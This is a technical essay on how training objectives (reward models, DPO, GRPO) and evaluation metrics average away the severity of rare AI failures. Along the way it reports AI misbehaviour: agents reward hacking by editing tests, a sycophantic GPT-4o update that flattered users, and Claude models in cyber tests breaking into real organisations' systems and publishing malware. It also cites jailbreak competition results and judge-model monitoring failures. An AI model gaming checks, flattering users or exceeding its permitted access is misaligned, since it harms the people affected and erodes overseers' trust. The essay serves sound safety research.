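Negativity bias and the peak-end rule can affect a rater's verdict only after the rater has noticed the failure. The table shows how much noticing matters, assuming that a rater who notices a fatal answer always rejects B and any other rater prefers B. It compares a perfect reader with one who notices 60% of fatal answers (the detection rate for weapons in 1,000 bags) and one who notices 27% (the rate for the rarest items in the game). The 60% and 27% rates come from visual search, so the results are only illustrative.

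| Share of fatal answers noticed | B rejected, batch of 100 | B rejected, batch of 1,000 | Batch size at which B loses half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 60% | 5.8% | 45% | 1,155 |
| 27% | 2.7% | 24% | 2,567 |

The first row matches the earlier result for uncapped scores, and overlooked failures help B further. The figures for larger batches are probably too favourable to A, because they assume a rater reads the thousandth answer as carefully as the first.

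Raters are therefore likely to give a severe failure too much weight only when it appears in the batch and is easy to recognise, such as an obscene reply among 20 outputs. People who hear about a shocking output in the news are likely to do the same, because someone else has already found it for them. When a failure is rare, technical or deep in a long batch, most raters will judge the batch without knowing about it.

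Giving a severe failure too little weight and failing to recognise it are problems that need different remedies. If a pharmacist reads all 100 answers, recognises the fatal one and still gives the batch 7 out of 10, more reading time won't help, but asking separately about the worst answer might. A student who mistook the fatal dose for a normal one will name some other answer as the worst, so the evaluator needs a rater who knows the subject. Neither change helps if the batch contains no fatal answer.

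### Models that read many outputs

The evidence on judge models applies more directly, since some of the tests use AI outputs, but most of them involve common errors rather than rare ones.

Judge models miss a lot too, and different models miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Pooling all the reviewers' findings raised the total to 93, and all seven remaining errors were deletions of information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also found that judge models had particular trouble detecting omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including taking several votes and rewording the prompt, failed to make detection usable. Some severe failures are omissions, such as an answer that leaves out a deadly drug interaction.

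A blatant error does not seem to distract AI reviewers from other errors in the same paper or make them more alert to those errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)*, each test copy of a scientific paper contained four planted errors. AI reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant.

A model's expectations about errors affect how much it checks. *Counting the Bandages (2026)* had a Claude model review AI-written financial summaries and told it how often such summaries contained errors. The model looked up more figures as the stated error rate rose, though not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. The prompt counted each check as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, which made it worthwhile to check everything once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. If each missed error meant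 a loss of 1,000 hours, the threshold would be 0.045%. A reviewer that knows failures are rare, but not how severe they are, could therefore reasonably check far too little.

As with the flight-booking agent, the failure may not appear in the text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution (2026)* gave a small judge model full transcripts of an agent's runs. Shown one failed run and one successful run, the judge would have rated the failed one as more suspect only about 43% of the time, no better than guessing. Success depended on the final state of a database, which the transcripts did not reliably show. The test used one model with one prompt, and a judge that could inspect the database would have had a better chance.

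A judge can also notice a problem without affecting the verdict. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a built-in judge, which wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of the notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where customers confirm an order. The judge could score only the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. None of the 125 conversations failed the automatic quality check, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A more perceptive judge would not have changed this, because the check never used the judge's scores or notes. These were recurring faults in one company's product, and nobody confirmed every note, but a note about a rare fatal error would not have affected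 the check either.

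## Where does averaging enter when models learn from human comparisons?

A rater may notice a fatal answer and know exactly how bad it is, but the training data usually has room for only one fact about a pair of answers, namely which one the rater preferred. The reward model learns from these choices by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its rewards fit the data. For each recorded pair, the loss is

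−ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_w is the reward of the winning answer and r_l is the reward of the losing answer. The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of comparisons in RLHF. The formula has no term for how much worse the losing answer was. An answer that loses because it is clumsily worded gets the same label as one that loses because it gives a fatal dose.

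### What a comparison can teach a reward model

Training on a pair pushes its two rewards apart. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gives to the rejected answer being the better one. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 0.7% when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 5. Once the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, training hardly lowers the rejected answer's reward any further, however harmful that answer is.

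If raters prefer System B's ordinary answers to System A's 55% of the time, those answers score 0.2 units higher than A's. As on the hospital's scale, B then keeps the higher average unless the fatal answer scores about 200 units below A's answers, and the training push to lower its score fades long before that.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers how likely raters are to choose one answer over another, provided that their choices follow the model's assumptions. Harm therefore counts only if it changes those probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because the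 choice frequencies are almost identical, the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets usually contain just one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

Reward models learn from many comparisons together, and chains of comparisons carry some information about the distance between answers. If raters choose answer 1 over answer 2 60% of the time, and answer 2 over answer 3 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they would choose answer 1 over answer 3 about 78% of the time. A chain could place a fatal answer below a useless one, and the useless one below a mediocre one. But each link measures how reliably raters can tell two answers apart. If they choose the useless answer over the fatal one 95% of the time, that link adds about 3 units, and a gap of 200 would take nearly 70 such links.

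Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better birthday message. A developer who cares mostly about medicine should choose the first model, and one who cares mostly about style should choose the second. Both developers would record the same two comparisons, so any method that uses only those comparisons must pick the same model for both. That model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

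In practice, training improves the average at the expense of some examples. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended up higher than at the start. The data contained no information about which examples could get worse without serious harm.

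One could avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption and maximise the share of comparisons that the model wins. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that some form of win rate is the only measure that follows from comparison data alone, if each comparison must count in proportion to how often it occurs. Their result allows stretching the win probabilities, so that the step from 99% to 99.9% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. Stretching does not recover severity, though, because two failures that every rater rejects both have a win probability of zero.

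### Summing over steps

An early version of the method allowed another kind of offsetting. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of finished answers. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives their formula, in which the probability of preferring a clip depends on R, the sum of the rewards of its steps:

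P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

Suppose a clip has 24 good steps worth 0.5 each and one harmful step worth −10, for a total of 2. A clip of 25 uneventful steps totals 0, so the formula predicts that people will choose the clip with the harmful step 88% of the time.

If people reject that clip, fitting will lower the reward of the harmful step, but only as far as needed to match their choices. A reward of −15 for that step brings the clip's total down to −3, which is enough to explain a rejection rate of 95%. In a much longer episode, 31 good steps would then outweigh the harmful one.

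The final step of RLHF maximises the average reward over all prompts, so high rewards for some answers offset low rewards for others. Within a single answer, a good sentence does not automatically offset a bad one, because reward models for chatbots usually score the whole answer at once.

### When raters compare groups of answers

Wang and colleagues compare whole groups of answers to the same prompt, which adds another average inside the loss. Their method extends DPO. For an answer y, let

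s(y) = ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability that it gave it before this training began. A positive s means that the answer has become more likely. Ordinary DPO lowers the loss −ln σ(β[s(w) − s(l)]) for a winning answer w and a losing answer l, where β is a constant that plays the same role as the penalty for drifting in RLHF. The multi-sample version replaces the single answers with averages over two groups of k answers:

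loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β × (mean of s over the winning group − mean of s over the losing group)

To see what this does to one member of the winning group, differentiate the loss with respect to that member's s. The result is a push upwards of size

(β / k) × (1 − σ(m))

Neither factor depends on which answer in the group is being updated. If a winning group has four excellent answers and one that recommends a fatal dose, the update pushes up all five log-probabilities with equal weight. Likewise, a good answer in the losing group is pushed down with the same weight as the worst one. The formula fixes only the weight of each push, so other comparisons may still make the fatal answer less likely overall.

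This follows from the formula, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on severe harm. They tested variety and bias, where equal weights make sense, and training on groups helped. On 80% of the test prompts asking for random numbers, a model trained on groups spread its answers more evenly than one trained with ordinary DPO. Its stories also covered genres more evenly. For pictures of people at work, the gender index, which runs from 0 to 0.5, was 0.353 with groups and 0.283 with single comparisons.

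Training reinforces a fatal answer only if the group containing it also wins its comparison. If a rater averages scores on the hospital's scale, B's group loses to A's whenever it contains a failure and has fewer than 36 answers. Wang and colleagues used at most six outputs per group, so a careful rater would have rejected such a group, and training would have made the fatal answer less likely.

But careful raters do not always choose the winners. In one of the experiments, each prompt had a winning group of five responses from a large Llama 3 model and a losing group of five from a smaller one. The larger model won by default because its answers are better on average, so any harmful response it gave would have joined the winning group without anyone reading it. Single comparisons labelled this way have the same weakness. Using larger groups does not fix it, because training reinforces each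 failure less but the groups contain proportionally more failures.

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses a different loss for groups. It treats the comparison as a draw of one answer from both groups combined, and trains the model to raise the probability that the draw comes from the preferred group. Differentiating the basic version of the loss shows that training still pushes up the probability of every preferred answer, including any harmful one, and pushes harder on answers it has already made more likely.

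Their weighted version scores each answer individually. Answers that score above the average for their prompt go into the preferred group, the rest go into the rejected group, and answers further from the average get more weight. With scores of 7, 7, 7 and 0, the average is 5.25, so the last answer is rejected and gets the most weight. This keeps a harmful answer out of the preferred group, provided that someone or something has scored every answer and recognised the danger.

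### Winning on most of the pairs

Unlike averaging, a majority rule doesn't let a large enough loss outweigh many small wins. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to find objects in houses and asked people to compare groups of the robots' journeys. They wanted to learn how much each person cared about goals such as speed, exploration and avoiding collisions. In their mathematical analysis, they pair each journey in one group with a journey in the other, and the first group wins if it wins more than αM of the M pairs, where α is a threshold above one half.

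With five pairs and a threshold of two thirds, a group needs four wins. A group with four wins would therefore win overall whether the robot brushed against a chair or knocked over a child in the fifth journey. After each verdict, the method discards the priorities that produced the losing group, so one such verdict could rule out the more cautious ones.

For Systems A and B, the majority rule hides a failure in much smaller groups than averaging does. Suppose each of B's ordinary answers beats the answer from A that it is paired with. With a threshold of two thirds, B wins despite one failure in groups of four or more answers, whereas with averaging on the capped scale, B wins only in groups of more than 36. If raters could give the failure −1,000, averaging would reject B in groups of up to about 5,000 answers, but the majority rule's verdict would not change.

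Hwang and colleagues estimated people's priorities slightly more accurately from 25 comparisons between groups of two journeys than from 500 comparisons between single journeys. Groups of two are also the safest case under the rule, because a group must win both pairs to meet a threshold above one half.

### How group normalisation removes severity

Severity can disappear again even if the reward model has measured it well. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that became popular through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model in training writes G answers and each one receives a reward. GRPO then converts each reward r_i into an "advantage":

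A_i = (r_i − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the effect is. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers sampled 16 answers per question.

Suppose that all but one of the G answers receive reward r, and the remaining, worse answer receives r − d.

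1. The mean is r − d/G.

2. The bad answer lies d(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies d/G above it.

3. The variance is the average of the squared distances, which simplifies to d²(G − 1)/G². The standard deviation is therefore d√(G − 1)/G.

4. Dividing the bad answer's distance by the standard deviation gives

A_bad = −[d(G − 1)/G] / [d√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1)

The d cancels, so the advantages don't depend on how bad the bad answer was. With 16 answers, the bad one gets −√15, or about −3.87, and each of the others gets about 0.26. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the variance gives the bad answer −3.75.) With two answers, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that for groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. GRPO then discards the size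 of the difference, as a pairwise comparison does, even if the rewards are exact.

Real rewards rarely tie, so the advantage can still partly reflect how bad an answer is. Suppose the other 15 rewards have a standard deviation of 1. A bad answer 3 units below their mean then gets an advantage of −2.3, one 10 units below gets −3.6, and one 1,000 units below gets −3.87. The advantage can't go below −√(G − 1) for any set of rewards, so under GRPO it can differ clearly between a mediocre answer and a bad one, but hardly differs between a bad answer and a catastrophic one.

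Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the bad answer's advantage becomes −d(G − 1)/G, which is proportional to d.

| How much worse the bad answer is than the other 15 | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.87 | −0.09 |
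| 7 | −3.87 | −6.56 |
| 1,000 | −3.87 | −937.5 |

As the first row shows, the division also makes a trivial slip look as serious as a disaster. Liu and colleagues removed the division for a related reason. On mathematics questions with right-or-wrong rewards, it gives extra weight to those the model almost always or almost never gets right.

They also stopped dividing by the length of the answer. The original algorithm penalizes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a wrong 1,000-token answer half as much as each token in a wrong 500-token answer. It would therefore penalize each token less when a fatal dose appears in a long answer than when the same dose appears in a short one.

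*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that removing the division makes the updates more variable. An advantage of −937.5 could dominate a whole round of training. GRPO also has a clipping rule that stops pushing an answer down once its probability has fallen by a set fraction in that round. This limits the effect of a large advantage, with or without the division.

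One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which Liu and colleagues say is more common in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's batches contained 512 answers to 32 questions. If one answer in such a batch is slightly worse than the others and another is catastrophic, both scores are divided by the same number, so they remain different. There is still a floor, but it drops to −√511, or about −22.6.

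Neither remedy helps when every answer to a prompt is equally bad. If all 16 answers recommend the same fatal dose and receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent" groups. DAPO, another variant, excludes them from training. Other researchers replace the group's mean with a constant reference, so a group of 16 fatal answers still produces a correction.

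Dr. GRPO can preserve differences in severity only if the rewards reflect them. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Those labels do not distinguish a mildly unsafe response from a lethal one, so no change to the advantage formula can restore the difference.

### Reward models that record severity

Several research groups have tried to put the missing information into the rewards. The smallest change is to teach a reward model which of two violations is worse. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model this way, and that model ordered responses by severity more accurately than the others tested. Most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result shows that a model can learn an intended order, but not how well it would handle new kinds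 of harm. Learning the order also doesn't teach a model how much worse one violation is than another, so it might score a rude answer only slightly above a lethal one.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the distance between two outputs from how quickly people choose between them, since quick choices often reflect strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method ranks each rater's comparisons separately by speed. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster choices. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61–83% of the data.

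Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their work with a choice between a consistently mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. They use response time as a signal of how strong a preference is, but it is a doubtful guide to that choice. Raters can reject an obvious spelling error as fast as an obvious poison, and a pharmacist may need a minute to find a misplaced decimal point in a dose, which the method would treat as a weak preference. Agreement between raters, which they also use as a signal, fails in the same way if only one rater in five spots the error.

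Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers directly how much better one response is than another. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This reportedly took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. A modified form of DPO then trains the model so that the gap between its implied rewards for the two responses matches the stated price.

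To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge which whole model they preferred. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Training on prices was right in 92% of the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed.

In a full training run, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often. When cases were weighted by price, the new method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. The new method did worse than DPO where the responses differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. A hospital would want this trade, which gives up some polish to get more of the important answers right.

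These experiments did not test rare severe harm, and the range of prices may be too narrow to cover it. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a high price, the labeller valued the improvement at 6.34, and the worse response was a spreadsheet error message. In their example of a low price, the value was 0.13, about a fiftieth as much. For A to beat B, avoiding the fatal answer would have to be worth about 1,000 times as much as B's ordinary advantage. Labellers might name a price that high for a fatal dose, but only if they recognised the danger and no budget limited what they could name.

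OpenAI grades severity in the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. One grader scores how helpful an answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how well it follows the safety rules, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Mild violations get intermediate safety scores and severe ones get 0. A well-written answer that gives dangerous instructions therefore gets no reward, because helpfulness can't offset harm within a single answer. Some other methods score helpfulness and harm separately and limit the average harm score, which brings back averaging over outputs. Yuan and colleagues report that the mistakes remaining after training were less severe than those of models trained simply to refuse harmful requests. Grading mild violations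 may have helped, since it rewards a small breach more than a large one.

But the scale still goes no lower than 0, so a lethal answer gets the same reward as a harmless but useless one. Like the hospital's capped scale, this reward can still favour System B.

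## What do benchmark scores and release tests leave out?

Developers test a model before releasing it, and managers and customers usually see the results as a handful of scores. These scores may leave out severity even if the training reward recorded it. How much a severe failure lowers a score depends on the score's formula and on which situations the test includes.

### What the common scores do with a severe failure

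A mean score lets ordinary answers outweigh the failure, which is how System B beat System A by 7.193 to 7.0. A violation rate, the share of outputs that break a rule, avoids this because it doesn't depend on how helpful the other answers are. It puts A ahead of B, at 0% against 0.1%, if the test is large enough to include a failure. But it counts every violation equally, however severe. A chatbot that is rude in five answers out of 1,000 has a rate of 0.5%, so it looks five times worse than B.

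The rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. A company worried about persistent attackers should care more about the 26% figure.

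Some scores are averages of rates. Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for example by editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. For each of 25 scenarios, it records the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then reports the mean of those shares. In November 2026 the mean was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

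These gaps indicate which models cheat more on this set of tasks. But an agent could average 8.0% by cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario, or by always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23. It could average 0.8% by cheating a fifth of the time in a single scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would want to see the rate for each of the 25 scenarios.

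Combined indexes compress the results further. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that merges five evaluations into one score for how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A reader can't tell from that score whether a model lost points by refusing a question about cleaning products or by explaining how to make a poison.

### The GPT-4o update

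Win rates don't measure the size of a loss, and they depend on who picks the winner. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. If users like a harmful answer from the new version, it counts in that version's favour.

OpenAI relied partly on such tests when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Offline tests, which use prepared prompts rather than live users, had generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. But the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

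In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and the company released the model because the results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

Unlike System B's failure, sycophancy was common in the new version. A larger sample would have produced more flattering answers and probably more satisfied users. The most serious harm would have come in a minority of conversations, such as one where the model encourages a user who wants to stop taking a necessary medicine. That user might well prefer the new version. The scores left out this harm because nobody had asked about it, and the experts who noticed something had no score for recording it.

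### Scoring the worst of several answers

One alternative to the mean is worst-at-k, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same prompt. Evaluators usually collect n answers, with n at least as large as k, and average over every possible choice of k of them. If s_1 is the lowest score and s_n the highest, then

worst-at-k = Σ s_i × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs over all n answers. Answer i is the worst of the k chosen when the other k − 1 all come from the n − i answers ranked above it. Suppose nine answers score 7.2 and one scores 0. The mean is 6.48, but worst-at-5 is 3.6 and worst-at-10 is 0.

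OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 doctors, made the measure better known. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores had doubled within a year, but that the scores of leading models still fell by a third in the worst case. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same measure to 60 cases, with ten answers per case. At k = 10, the score of the specialised model MedGPT fell by about a third, and those of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds. These models are now old, but the falls show how much a mean can hide about a model's answers to one question.

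Worst-at-k would still rank System B above System A at the values of k that these studies used. If each of B's answers has a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the expected worst of k answers is 7.2 × 0.999^k. At k = 10 this is 7.13, still above A's 7.0, and B scores below A only when k is 29 or more. The evaluator may also never see a failure, because 60 cases with ten answers each would include no fatal answers from B about 55% of the time.

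Percentiles can miss rare failures entirely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a model's mean score and its "unreliability", the gap between its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores on the same task. This gap is useful for models whose quality varies a lot from run to run, but failures that happen less than 10% of the time can't move the 10th percentile. B's 10th and 90th percentiles are both 7.2, so its unreliability is zero.

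| Score | System A | System B | Which system looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.193 | B |
| Share of direct comparisons won | 0.1% | 99.9% | B |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 7.2 | B |
| Worst-at-10 | 7.0 | 7.13 | B |
| Worst-at-100 | 7.0 | 6.51 | A |
| Violation rate | 0% | 0.1% | A |

The table assumes that B's failure can happen on any prompt. If B instead always gave a fatal answer to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others, its mean and violation rate would stay the same. But the worst of 100 answers to the same prompt would be no different from the first, so worst-at-100 would average 7.193 and B would look better again. Repeating a prompt reveals failures that happen only some of the time, but it doesn't help find the prompt on which the system always fails.

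### Requiring success every time

For agents, evaluators often grade an episode simply as a success or a failure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight attempts scores 87.5% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 4. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, but an agent's other attempts don't help a customer whose booking it cancelled by mistake.

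In the benchmark, an agent helps simulated customers with shop orders or flights, and an episode succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and often failed on others.

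Later benchmarks also use pass^k. On *T1-Bench* (2026), the best of 12 models, Gemma4-31B-IT, had a pass@k of 61.33% and a pass^k of 41.14%, so about a fifth of its sets of attempts included both successes and failures. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses pass^k as its main measure on a banking version of τ-bench, where single attempts by leading models succeeded only around 25% of the time. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate to separate consistency from ability. This ratio would be about 0.41 for GPT-4o on the shop tasks, while an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest would get the maximum of 1.

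Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds, not how much harm its failures do. An agent that politely gives up and one that refunds the wrong customer both simply fail. An agent can also pass despite breaking the shop's policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if it processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement, the database still ends up as expected.

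### Grading the harm

Medicine has the most developed severity scales. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 cases from questions doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed actions a doctor might take in each case, and three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 no clear harm either way. A grading model then checks which of these actions an AI's answer recommends.

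Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four specialised clinical tools, and found that the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. They also calculated that doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A violation rate that counts only dangerous advice would give a perfect score to a chatbot that never answers, even though doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in more cases than any of the models did.

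The main score in the study is an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, R is the share of the necessary actions that it recommended, and more severe items carry more weight in both. This F1 score is still a kind of average, so enough correct minor advice can make up for a severe error. The study separately reports the share of cases with a severe error, which correct minor advice doesn't reduce. Neither figure distinguishes a severe error from a much worse one, because both errors fall in the top tier.

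Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise move it down one tier. They chose this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy, and it prevents one anxious rater from inflating the figures. But it can also downgrade severe errors whose danger is hard to recognise. If each doctor independently recognises a severe danger 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time.

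Model judges may be less suited to rating harm on a scale. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an agreement level of 0.042 between language models on absolute scores, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The grading model in the NOHARM study had an easier task because doctors had already set the severity of each action, and the model only had to match answers to their list. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

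Results by severity can also show whether a model is more careful when the possible harm is greater. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on cases in which a clinician had already suggested harmful next steps. GPT-5, at its high setting, repeated 59.3% of the suggestions that could do mild harm, 48.5% of the moderate ones, 37.7% of the severe ones and 25.9% of those that could kill. The rate fell as severity rose in fourteen of the models. A single overall rate for GPT-5 would have hidden both this decline and the fact that the model still repeated about a quarter of the potentially lethal suggestions.

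The study then kept only the steps that a model recommended in most of its runs. This would remove every potentially lethal suggestion for ten of the 21 models. The other 11 made at least some of these suggestions in most of their runs, so a vote among a model's own answers would not remove them.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are, and then combine the two:

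safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Only the worst violation in a task counts, which prevents averaging within an episode.

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of its tasks gets the same safety score, 0.975, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5%. The separate figures show the difference, with an average severity of 0.25 for the first agent and 1 for the second. But the severity scale is capped, so even the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one.

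Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness to changes in the task. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare violations. Instead, they treat safety as a separate requirement, so strong results elsewhere cannot make up for failing it.

The separation matters because the overall score includes a consistency measure, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. An agent that always fails a task gets the full score of 1 on this measure, the same as an agent that always succeeds. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants predictable behaviour, but it also gives the full score to an agent that fails by deleting the same records every time.

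Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose sharply. Safety improved more, as the newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. However, the test used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Running each task five times gives 130 episodes. By the rule of three, even if none of them contained a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The actual upper limit is higher because five runs of the same task are not independent.

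Developers' own guidance now mentions severity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. It covers both requests for harmful content and harmless questions with risky answers, such as what the right dose of a drug is. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, is more specific about reporting. It asks for cases at several levels of severity so that researchers can report results for each level.

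The same document suggests at least 1,000 different items for evaluations in which each item is a single question and answer. If an evaluator splits these equally among four levels of severity, each level has 250 items, and finding no failures at the most severe level shows only that the failure rate there is probably below 1.2%. The document also recommends averaging several runs of each item, although an evaluator who does so can still report the worst run at each level.

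A target for severe errors also needs to measure them as a share of all outputs, rather than as a share of errors. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers, gives an example target that 90% of a model's errors should cause inconvenience rather than "egregious error". A model that makes 1,000 errors on the example's 10,000 posts can meet this target even if 100 of them are egregious. A model that makes only ten errors, two of them egregious, misses the target despite doing far less harm. A limit on egregious errors per 10,000 posts would rank the two models correctly.

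### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. In each run, a model tried to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

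In the most damaging incident, four runs of one exercise led to attacks on a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that the company had not overlooked many such break-ins, but weaker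 evidence about severe failures that leave no trace of internet access.

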